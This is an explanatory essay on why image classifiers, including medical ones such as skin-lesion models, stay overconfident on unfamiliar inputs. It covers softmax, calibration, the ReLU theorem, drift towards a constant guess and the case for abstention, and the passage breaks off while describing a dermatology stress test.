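# Overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and the case for abstention in medical AI

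## What a classifier's confidence means and when an input is unfamiliar

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In medicine, the input may be a scan, a skin photograph or a set of blood results, and the classes are usually diagnoses. The model learns from examples that people have labelled. It then returns an answer and a probability for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Its answers to those unfamiliar inputs are often wrong and often have a high probability, so a clinician gets little warning. One response is abstention, in which the model gives no prediction for a doubtful case and refers it to a person.

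Suppose a skin model learned from photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and nevi, which are ordinary moles. If a patient has a seborrheic keratosis, a common harmless growth that is neither, the model can only return "melanoma" or "nevus", and both are wrong. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) ran this test on real photographs in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*. According to the dermatology review *Navigating the AI tide*, many studies that report high accuracy use this kind of two-class task, while a working dermatologist has to choose among many diagnoses.

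### From scores to probabilities

Most image classifiers are neural networks that turn an image into one raw score per class, called a logit. Training adjusts the network's weights over many passes through the training set to raise the probability of the label a person gave each image. It usually does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, a quantity calculated only from images in the training set.

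The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

A three-class skin model might assign a photograph logits of 2 for melanoma, 1 for nevus and 0 for a third disease. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts melanoma, and its confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class, is 0.67.

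Because of the division, the probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, leaving nothing for "none of these". A developer can add a class called "other", but the classifier has to learn that class from examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything else. The formula also discards the overall level of the logits. Only the differences between them matter, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. If uniformly low logits were a sign that an image resembled none of the known diseases, the probabilities would not show it.

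The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. Raising the first logit in the example from 2 to 6 increases the confidence from 0.67 to 0.99. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many high-confidence errors to this property. In its experiment, a network that classifies handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The reason logits can grow large on inputs far from the training data has more to do with the network than with the softmax.

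### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

Statisticians call any case outside the training data "out-of-sample". Every new patient is out-of-sample, and a good model handles most of them well. The trouble comes from a narrower group, inputs of a kind the training data did not represent, which researchers call "out-of-distribution". A new photograph of an ordinary mole, from the same clinic and camera as the training images, is a familiar input, while the keratosis is an unfamiliar one. Developers commonly test on cases from the same source as the training data, which tends to hide this difference. The practice rests on the belief that new inputs will be of the same kinds as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption.

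Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. In one form, covariate shift, the diagnoses stay the same but the inputs look different. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) give examples in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images. They trained a model to distinguish brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of cognitively normal people, and held back every scan from one make of scanner as the shifted data. For a model that recognises surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations, they used frames clouded by smoke from burnt tissue.

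Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as a stroke or a large brain tumour in a scan given to the Alzheimer's model, or the keratosis given to the melanoma model. However good the model is, it then has "no hope of reaching a correct label" (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025).

An unseen variant of a known disease falls between the two. Creux, Zehraoui and colleagues (2023), in *A3SOM, abstained explainable semi-supervised neural network based on self-organizing map*, give the example of a cancer subtype that oncologists discover only as they study more patients. The new subtype may look unusual, but "cancer" is still the right answer if the model's task is to tell cancer from healthy tissue, whereas a model that has to name the subtype has no correct label to choose.

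A disease may be far more common at a hospital than in the training data, even though each scan looks ordinary. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021), a review of uncertainty in medical machine learning, lists this as label shift. It can make the model's probabilities wrong, but it can't be detected from any single input.

Researchers disagree about which of these inputs a model should refuse. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as familiar, since a classifier ought to be able to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that covariate shift ranges from harmless blemishes to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that medical training data can seldom cover them all. CT scans of the Alzheimer's patients are a hard case for *COOkeD*'s view. Strictly, they are covariate-shifted, because the patients and their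 diagnoses have not changed, but brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT and the model should not be reading these scans. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore classify them as unfamiliar. That seems right for a hospital, where what matters is whether anyone can rely on the output.

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. Near inputs resemble it, as the stroke scan does for the Alzheimer's model, while far inputs are plainly unrelated, such as an MRI of the heart or a photograph of a car. Papers define the two categories differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) counts a disease missing from training as near and a different type of image as far. *MARVEL* (2026) counts a new camera and even a different body region as near, and only everyday photographs as far. A claim that a method detects far inputs therefore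 means little unless readers know what the testers counted as far. Near inputs are harder to detect, and they are the ones a clinic will actually encounter.

### Calibration, and why it does not travel

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. If only 65 are, the model is overconfident. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

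ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose 100 predictions average 0.95 in confidence and 85 are right, while another 100 average 0.65 and 61 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.04, and the ECE is 0.07.

The figure depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets. A useless model can also score perfectly. If a fifth of all lesions are melanomas and the rest are nevi, a model that returns "nevus, 80%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated but never detects a melanoma. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes, so it also penalises predictions that fail to separate sick patients from healthy ones.

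The larger limitation is that calibration depends on the population of cases as well as the model. If the skin model classifies 100 moles and melanomas at 0.9 confidence and gets 90 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those cases. If it also classifies 50 seborrheic keratoses at 0.9 and gets all 50 wrong, only 60% of its 150 predictions at that confidence are correct. The model has not changed, and its earlier test result was accurate for the patients in that test.

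*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of producing probabilities on images distorted by increasing amounts. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out familiar data, gave low calibration error on mildly distorted images, but the error rose markedly as the distortion grew. Young and colleagues found that skin models calibrated on one dataset were overconfident on others.

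More recent models do better on part of the problem. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides, and tested them on real changes of scanner, population or staining. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Further correction still improved their calibration, but corrections that helped on shifted images often made calibration worse on familiar ones. In all these tests, the right answer was among the classes the model could choose from. When a patient's disease is not among them, every prediction is wrong, so any confidence is too high.

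### Two sources of doubt

Low confidence can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the case itself, as when a photograph is blurred or a lesion looks equally like melanoma and nevus. More training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle reduce. Kompa and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a small experiment on heart disease. They resampled a patient dataset at random 1,000 times, fitted a simple statistical model to each version, and compared the risks these models gave to two patients. The average risks were similar, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. The second patient's estimate therefore depended much more on which data happened to be in the training set, which a doctor could not tell from the averages alone.

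Each source of doubt suggests a reason to abstain. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot separate the known classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. These categories match the two uncertainties only loosely, because ambiguity rejection also covers doubt caused by a model too simple for its task, such as a straight line where the true boundary is curved. The reason for rejection affects what happens after the referral. A dermatologist may easily recognise a keratosis that is unfamiliar to the model, but may be as unsure as the model about a truly ambiguous photograph, in which case the patient needs a biopsy.

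Softmax confidence is poorly suited to distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Creux and colleagues describe a novelty rule that abstains when the highest class probability is too low, and an ambiguity rule that abstains when the top two probabilities are too close. With two softmax classes, these rules are equivalent because the probabilities must sum to 1, so a top probability of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the other class. Earlier researchers had described the rules for networks with sigmoid outputs, which score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once.

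A worse problem is that confidence tends to rise with distance from the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer flips from one class to the other, even for unfamiliar inputs. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that this makes sense only where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position reflects the model's built-in assumptions, so distance from it means very little. An unfamiliar lesion can therefore receive high confidence for no good reason, just because it is far from the boundary.

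### Measuring detection

A detector of unfamiliar inputs computes a score for each case, such as softmax confidence, and flags cases whose scores fall beyond a threshold. The most common measure of a detector's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar case as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

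Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, a score can be badly calibrated and still useful. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, confidence on noise averaged 91%, yet the AUROC was 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher. Confidence can also be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Gutbrod and colleagues' instrument model averaged 79% confidence when it labelled familiar frames "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which contained other instruments. Detection methods that rely on the model's output had an average AUROC of about 34% on those frames, below the 50% expected from chance.

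The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95) measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. Gutbrod and colleagues define it as the share of unfamiliar cases that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar cases pass. A lower rate is better. In papers that count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, FPR@95 is instead the share of familiar cases flagged when the detector finds 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

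Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition outside the training data, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 5% of everyone else. This detector is excellent by the usual standards, but it raises about 50 false alarms along with the 9 correct ones.

### What fail-safe would mean

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it falls into the least harmful state when it cannot work properly. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, describes the railway semaphore, whose arm drops to STOP if the cable breaks, and the air brake, which is held off by air pressure, so that a burst line stops the train. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, adds the dead man's handle, which stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Hansson also argues that safe design has to cover dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability, and an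 unknown disease presented to a skin model is surely one of those. Varshney applies the idea to machine learning, where a model fails safely if it reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and leaves the case to a person.

An ordinary softmax classifier answers unless something stops it. This default is backwards by the standard of railway signalling, where idle signals stay at danger until someone clears the line. A classifier that followed the same rule would withhold its answer unless there was positive evidence that the case resembled its training data.

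Leveson says a system can be moved into a safe state only if such a state exists and there is enough time to reach it. Referral to a dermatologist meets both conditions when a mole can wait a week. In an emergency department at night, with no specialist available, abstaining may itself cause harm, so whether the classifier should abstain depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Even where referral is safe, abstention is a weaker safeguard than the semaphore, whose arm drops when the cable breaks without anything having to detect the break. An abstaining model depends on a score that must first pick out the unfamiliar case. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, describes industrial protection systems that also depend on detection as not completely fail-safe, because they work on demand only with a certain probability.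 Leveson advises that the detector in such a system must be extremely reliable and that a monitor should be independent of the device it monitors. Softmax confidence is not independent, because it comes from the same network, with the same gaps in its training, as the answer it is supposed to check.

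## Why models stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

Soon after deep networks became good at recognising images, researchers noticed that these networks could be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published "fooling images", which looked like static or abstract patterns to a person but which a network put in a familiar class with high confidence. The obvious repair was to reject any image whose top probability fell below a threshold. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reported that a threshold improved the handling of unknown objects somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

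Fooling images are artificial, because someone searched for inputs that produce high confidence. A clinic is more likely to give a model an ordinary photograph of the wrong thing. The training objective, the softmax and the way logits grow with distance from the data all contribute to overconfidence on such photographs.

### Training constrains the network only near its examples

The training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.010 when p is 0.99 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. It never reaches zero, so the optimiser can keep lowering it by pushing the logits apart, long after the network classifies the image correctly. This does little harm on the training images, because the confident answers are right.

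The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes, has 50,000 training images. Each consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the training images are sparse points in a 3,072-dimensional space. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) point out in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that training does not necessarily constrain a network's output away from such points, and call its behaviour there "very much undefined". A low training loss is therefore no evidence that the network's predictions will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. The network still computes an output for those inputs, using weights tuned on the training images.

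### Softmax keeps the comparison and drops the evidence

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so even very low logits can produce high confidence. For an unfamiliar growth, the melanoma-or-nevus model might output logits of −20 for melanoma and −25 for nevus. Its confidence in melanoma would then be 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.993, whereas a dermatologist who found both diagnoses so implausible would consider others.

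In practice, the overall level of the logits carries some information, even though the training loss, like the softmax, depends only on the differences between them. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier experiments had shown the largest raw logit can separate known classes from unknown ones better than softmax confidence. A common explanation, called the familiarity hypothesis, is that a trained network contains detectors for patterns that were common in its training images, and an unknown object activates fewer of them, so the logits fall. If they all fall by the same amount, softmax confidence doesn't change.

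A score that keeps the level of the logits can still miss most unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* covers 14 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. It evaluates several scores computed from the models' logits, including the largest raw logit. On average, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

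### Linear scores grow with distance

Consider a model with a single input, the diameter x of a skin lesion in millimetres, which gives the probability of melanoma as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5(x − 10)))

Suppose all the lesions in the model's training data measured between 5 and 15 mm. The model gives a 12 mm lesion a 0.73 probability of being melanoma. For a 30 mm lesion, twice the size of the largest lesion in its training data, the probability is 0.99995, even though a brown patch that wide could easily be a harmless birthmark. The probability is so high because the model's score is linear and keeps rising by 0.5 per millimetre beyond the sizes it was trained on.

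A deep network's output doesn't have to follow a straight line as its input changes, but many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which allow only a finite number of bends. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in almost every direction, such a network behaves like the lesion model once the input is far enough from the training data.

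The proof starts by dividing the input space into regions. Within each region, the same units stay on and the same units stay off, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of V and one entry of a for each class. This also holds for networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections. Because a network has finitely many units, it has finitely many on-off patterns, and so there are finitely many regions, each with flat sides and its own V and a.

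Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one it never leaves.

In that last region the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The first term scales with α, while aₖ stays constant. The class with the largest vₖ·x therefore overtakes the rest as α increases, its lead grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Suppose vₖ·x is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, and their constants are 0, 5 and 0. At α = 10 the logits are 3, 7 and 1, and the model picks the second class with a confidence of 0.98. At α = 100 they are 30, 25 and 10, and it picks the first class with a confidence of 0.993.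 At α = 200 its confidence in the first class is 0.9999997.

The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows. If the two highest-scoring classes had identical rows, the gap between their scores could not grow, and they would go on sharing the probability. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. They also say that nobody knows how to make training produce such a violation deliberately, so the exception does not offer a way to prevent overconfidence.

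Temperature scaling cannot fix this overconfidence. Dividing every logit by a constant T also divides the gap between the largest logit and the others by T, but a gap that grows without limit will still do so after the division. An input only has to be about T times as far from the training data to reach the same confidence. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold fails too, because confidence eventually exceeds any threshold below 1. Any method that uses only the network's output has the same problem.

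Training the network to be unsure just outside its data is also not enough. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined a method that pushes predictions towards equal probabilities in the sparse areas around the training examples. The resulting classifier still gave arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show a similar pattern on a two-class toy problem. After extra training on unfamiliar examples, confidence fell just outside the data but rose again further out.

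Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to them. To see how much this matters, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then brought the values back into the valid range, and the CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the images. Most pixel values in such an image would be at their maximum, as in a grossly overexposed photograph. A network can therefore be highly confident on unfamiliar images within the valid range, but few clinics would produce images like these.

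### A classifier that does become unsure

Overconfidence far from the data is not a property of all classifiers. In a radial basis function network, the logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the sum runs over the training examples xₗ, each wₖₗ is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from every training example all the terms are close to zero, so all the logits are too. Equal logits give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, which is the least confident output possible.

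Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is then within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every input more than about 2.2 units from the training data gets a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 for each class. A model that abstains when its highest class probability is below 0.6 would abstain on all of them.

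The formula gives no protection within that distance of the training data. If a photograph of a keratosis is that close to some melanoma photographs, the network may label it melanoma with full confidence. Hein and colleagues describe proving a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks as an important open problem.

### How confident standard models are in practice

Hein and colleagues tested how ordinary networks behave on ordinary unfamiliar images. They trained four networks and recorded their average confidence on several kinds of input, including random noise smoothed to have some of the coarse structure of a photograph.

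| Training data | Own test images | Images from other datasets | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 10 classes | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 |
| House numbers (SVHN), 10 classes | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 |

With ten classes, a network that spread its probability evenly would have a confidence of 0.10. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.949 on its own test images and between 0.738 and 0.825 on unfamiliar ones, including house numbers, classrooms and noise. This drop was far too small to screen out the unfamiliar images. A threshold that let 95% of the familiar images pass also let through between 67% and 82% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on their source. The network was this overconfident even though Hein and colleagues had trained all four of their networks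 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence.

A figure like this applies only to one network and one type of input. The digit network averaged 0.46 on noise, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 0.91. They used a different architecture and did not smooth their noise. Neither network's training objective covered noise, so there was no reason to expect the results to match.

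Average confidence also depends on whether the inputs have been altered to raise it. Hein and colleagues used a search algorithm to change each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to maximize confidence. All four networks then had an average confidence of 1.00. The altered images still had no structure resembling the training data, so images that fool the networks remained easy to make. Extra training on such noise reduced the effect.

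### Drift towards a constant guess

Confidence falls between the columns of the table, although the theorem alone would suggest a rise. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this fall is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards a fixed value close to the best constant guess, which is the prediction that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training set. For a model that predicts a number and its uncertainty, it is the training average with a wide margin.

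Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets. They tested networks trained on photographs with sketches and artistic renderings of the same objects, and a network that estimates age with blurred faces. They tested a language model on product reviews by people whose writing was not in its training data. One medical example used images of skin lesions from patients in a different country. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a small classifier to tell the two apart and averaged the probability it gave to the right answer. This average is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when they are perfectly distinguishable. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the best constant guess.

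The distance shrank as the strangeness score rose. This held fairly consistently across three loss functions, for images and text, and for both convolutional networks and a transformer, the architecture behind language models. In the models that state a margin of error, the predicted spread grew on strange inputs, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that all outputs merely get smaller.

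The proposed mechanism involves the network's features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions in which the features of training images vary. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights shrinks them. This shrinkage accumulates across layers until the output depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in digit, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They also computed the output that a network would give if the features near its end were all zero, and it closely matched the best constant guess.

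The pattern has two reported exceptions, and in both the features grew. In the first, Kang and colleagues altered digit images slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error. The altered images were easy to tell from the originals, yet the predictions moved away from the constant guess. In the second, they added speckled noise to the faces given to the age-estimating network. Blur had moved its estimates towards the constant guess, but the noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

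The evidence is also limited to covariate shift, even though it spans eight datasets, so the right answer was always one that the model could give. The test closest to a new disease used unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues made the shift larger by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data, so this selection probably caused some of the drift in that test.

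#### Using the drift for abstention

If unfamiliar inputs push a network towards a known default, a developer can try to make that default safe. Kang and colleagues did this by training networks to predict the reward for each possible action. The system then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. A correct label earned +1, a wrong label −4 and abstention 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. The best predictions that stay the same for every input are therefore −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that falls back fully to these values abstains.

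On four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstention was never the right answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues do not present it as the best available method.

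This method depends on the classes being roughly balanced, and medical data seldom are. If 90% of the training images are nevi and 10% are melanomas, always answering "nevus" earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, which beats abstaining. A network that reverts to the best constant guess would therefore call every unfamiliar lesion a nevus. An ordinary classifier, trained without the reward scheme, does no better, because its best constant guess is "nevus, 90%". In a screening programme where 99% of scans are normal, reverting would mean calling an unfamiliar scan normal with 99% confidence. Kang and colleagues expect reversion to make predictions less certain, which is true for balanced classes, but with classes this unbalanced the default is a confident prediction that nothing is wrong.

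### How both findings can be true

The theorem and the experiments concern different ways of moving away from the training data, so both can be right even though they seem to contradict each other. Hein and colleagues fix a direction and increase the size of the input without limit. Kang and colleagues keep inputs within the valid range and change their content by blurring, redrawing or rotating them, and their theoretical analysis assumes inputs no larger than a fixed size.

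A logit depends on how large the features are and how well they align with the weights. Scaling up an input makes the features larger while their alignment eventually stops changing, so the leading logit grows. Blurring or redrawing an image usually weakens the alignment, so the logits shrink towards the constants. In a clinic, changes like these are much more common than extreme scaling. The theorem is still important because it proves that the architecture has no general safeguard, but it does not imply that confidence will be near 1 on every strange image.

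Kang and colleagues' result is only partly reassuring, because it describes averages over whole test sets. A model whose confidence averages 0.75 on unfamiliar images may still be almost certain about many of them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) shows that standard models still had a long tail of overconfident predictions, even on clearly unfamiliar images. Each of these could be a silent failure, a wrong answer that goes unflagged because the model's confidence is so high.

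### Why near inputs are the dangerous ones

If confidence depends on whether an input activates learned features, models are most likely to be confident about unfamiliar inputs that share features with a known class. Lang and colleagues call this the "familiarity trap": a model tends to mistake a new category for a known one that closely resembles it, and to do so with high confidence. By contrast, they point out, adapting a model to a new task is easier when that task resembles the old one. Their examples of fields where new categories are likely to resemble known ones include medicine and mushroom identification, where a poisonous species can look like an edible one.

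Training does little to make the network learn features that would tell such categories apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Fur or ears would be enough to distinguish a cat from the other two, and a dog has both. The features the network computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A detector that measured how far each image's features were from those of the training examples had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, the skin model can lower its loss by learning features that separate melanomas from ordinary moles, such as an irregular outline or uneven colour, but not by learning what separates melanomas from keratoses, because its training data contained no keratoses.

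Some of the missing information may exist inside the network without reaching the output. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small learned weights suppress features that would help to recognise an unknown class but do not help to tell the known classes apart. Their detector uses features from both before and after this suppression, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods. This result supports their proposal, but the detector cannot help with distinctions that the network never learned.

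The confidence figures fit this account in part. Hein and colleagues' digit network averaged 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise, so its confidence rose as the images looked more like digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel found something similar in a model trained on newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Its average confidence was 81% on tweets and 93% on blogs, which read more like newspapers. Blogs were also harder to detect as unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 61%, compared with 80% for tweets. Some of this model's confidence was justified, because words in blogs and tweets still have correct labels, but the digit network's confidence on letters was not, because none of its labels was correct for a letter.

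The CIFAR-10 results do not follow the same order, as the network was more confident on noise (0.83) than on photographs of other objects (0.76). How similar images look to a person is evidently not the same as how similar they are in the features a network uses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes striped textures on which ImageNet models were about as confident as on familiar photographs. The textures contain no object, but stripes may be useful for recognising several ImageNet animals. Similarly, no one would mistake the speckle on the faces for age, but it apparently activated whatever the network used to detect wrinkles.

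The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that a model will stay confident when an unfamiliar object appears beside a familiar one. If a photograph shows an ordinary mole next to a growth that belongs to none of the model's classes, the mole supplies all the expected features, and the logits stay high whatever the growth is.

### Transformers and foundation models

Many recent image models are transformers, which the theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover because it applies only to networks that are linear within each region. A transformer's attention layers break that condition by multiplying parts of the input by one another. Layer normalisation also breaks it by rescaling the features of each input to a standard size, so the features of an enormous input end up no larger than those of an ordinary one.

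Rashid and colleagues argue that the probability of one class can approach 1 far from the training data only if its logit exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit. This cannot happen if the layers after layer normalisation produce only bounded logits. The argument applies to vision transformers, which usually normalise just before their final layer. It does not extend to batch normalisation, which is common in older convolutional networks and rescales features using statistics from the training set. Batch normalisation keeps the logits of the training images bounded, but an unusual test image can still produce logits beyond those bounds.

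Ziomek and colleagues prove a related result for networks of infinite width, a standard idealisation, trained to predict a number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set and every input. This guarantee depends on how training proceeds from a random start. They also prove that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data as well as possible and still allow arbitrarily large outputs. In their experiments with small networks on one-dimensional data, the plain networks' predictions continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those of the normalised networks soon levelled off.

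A bounded logit can still produce a very confident prediction. In the lesion model, a lead of 10 was enough for a probability of 0.99995, and these results don't guarantee a bound below 10. Layer normalisation stops the logits from growing without limit, but the softmax still discards their overall level, and training still doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that features shrank similarly in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither, so normalisation does not seem to determine what happens at moderate distances from the training data.

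Tests on transformers support this. The 14 ImageNet models that accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar included both vision transformers and convolutional networks. Other factors also lead chatbots to guess, but the same weakness appears in an ordinary text classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports on a transformer that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on familiar pairs. On unfamiliar pairs, each made of a question and a sentence, its confidence was so high that more than 92% passed as familiar.

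Foundation models are more likely to contain the features that a narrow classifier lacks, because they learn from far more varied images. The same work tested this with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. To find out what its features contained, the researchers trained a second classifier on them, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No deployed system would have those unfamiliar examples. Even with them, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on unfamiliar images that resembled the ImageNet classes. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but performance improved extremely slowly with size. Detectors without access to the unfamiliar examples did considerably worse, because they had no way to determine which of the model's many features would matter for the next unknown class.

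## What medical image models do with diseases and scans they were not trained on

Fewer studies have tested overconfidence on medical data than on ordinary photographs, and nearly all the medical studies use stored images or records with known outcomes. Researchers can therefore compare a model's confidence with the truth, but they cannot see how a wrong answer would have affected the patient.

### Skin diseases outside the list

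In 2021, Young and colleagues tested a model that averaged the outputs of five networks to distinguish melanomas from moles. On three sets of photographs, it did so about as well as the dermatologists who had judged the same pictures. The researchers then gave it images of 1,518 seborrheic keratoses and 132 actinic keratoses (rough patches of sun-damaged skin that occasionally become cancerous), neither of which was in its training data.

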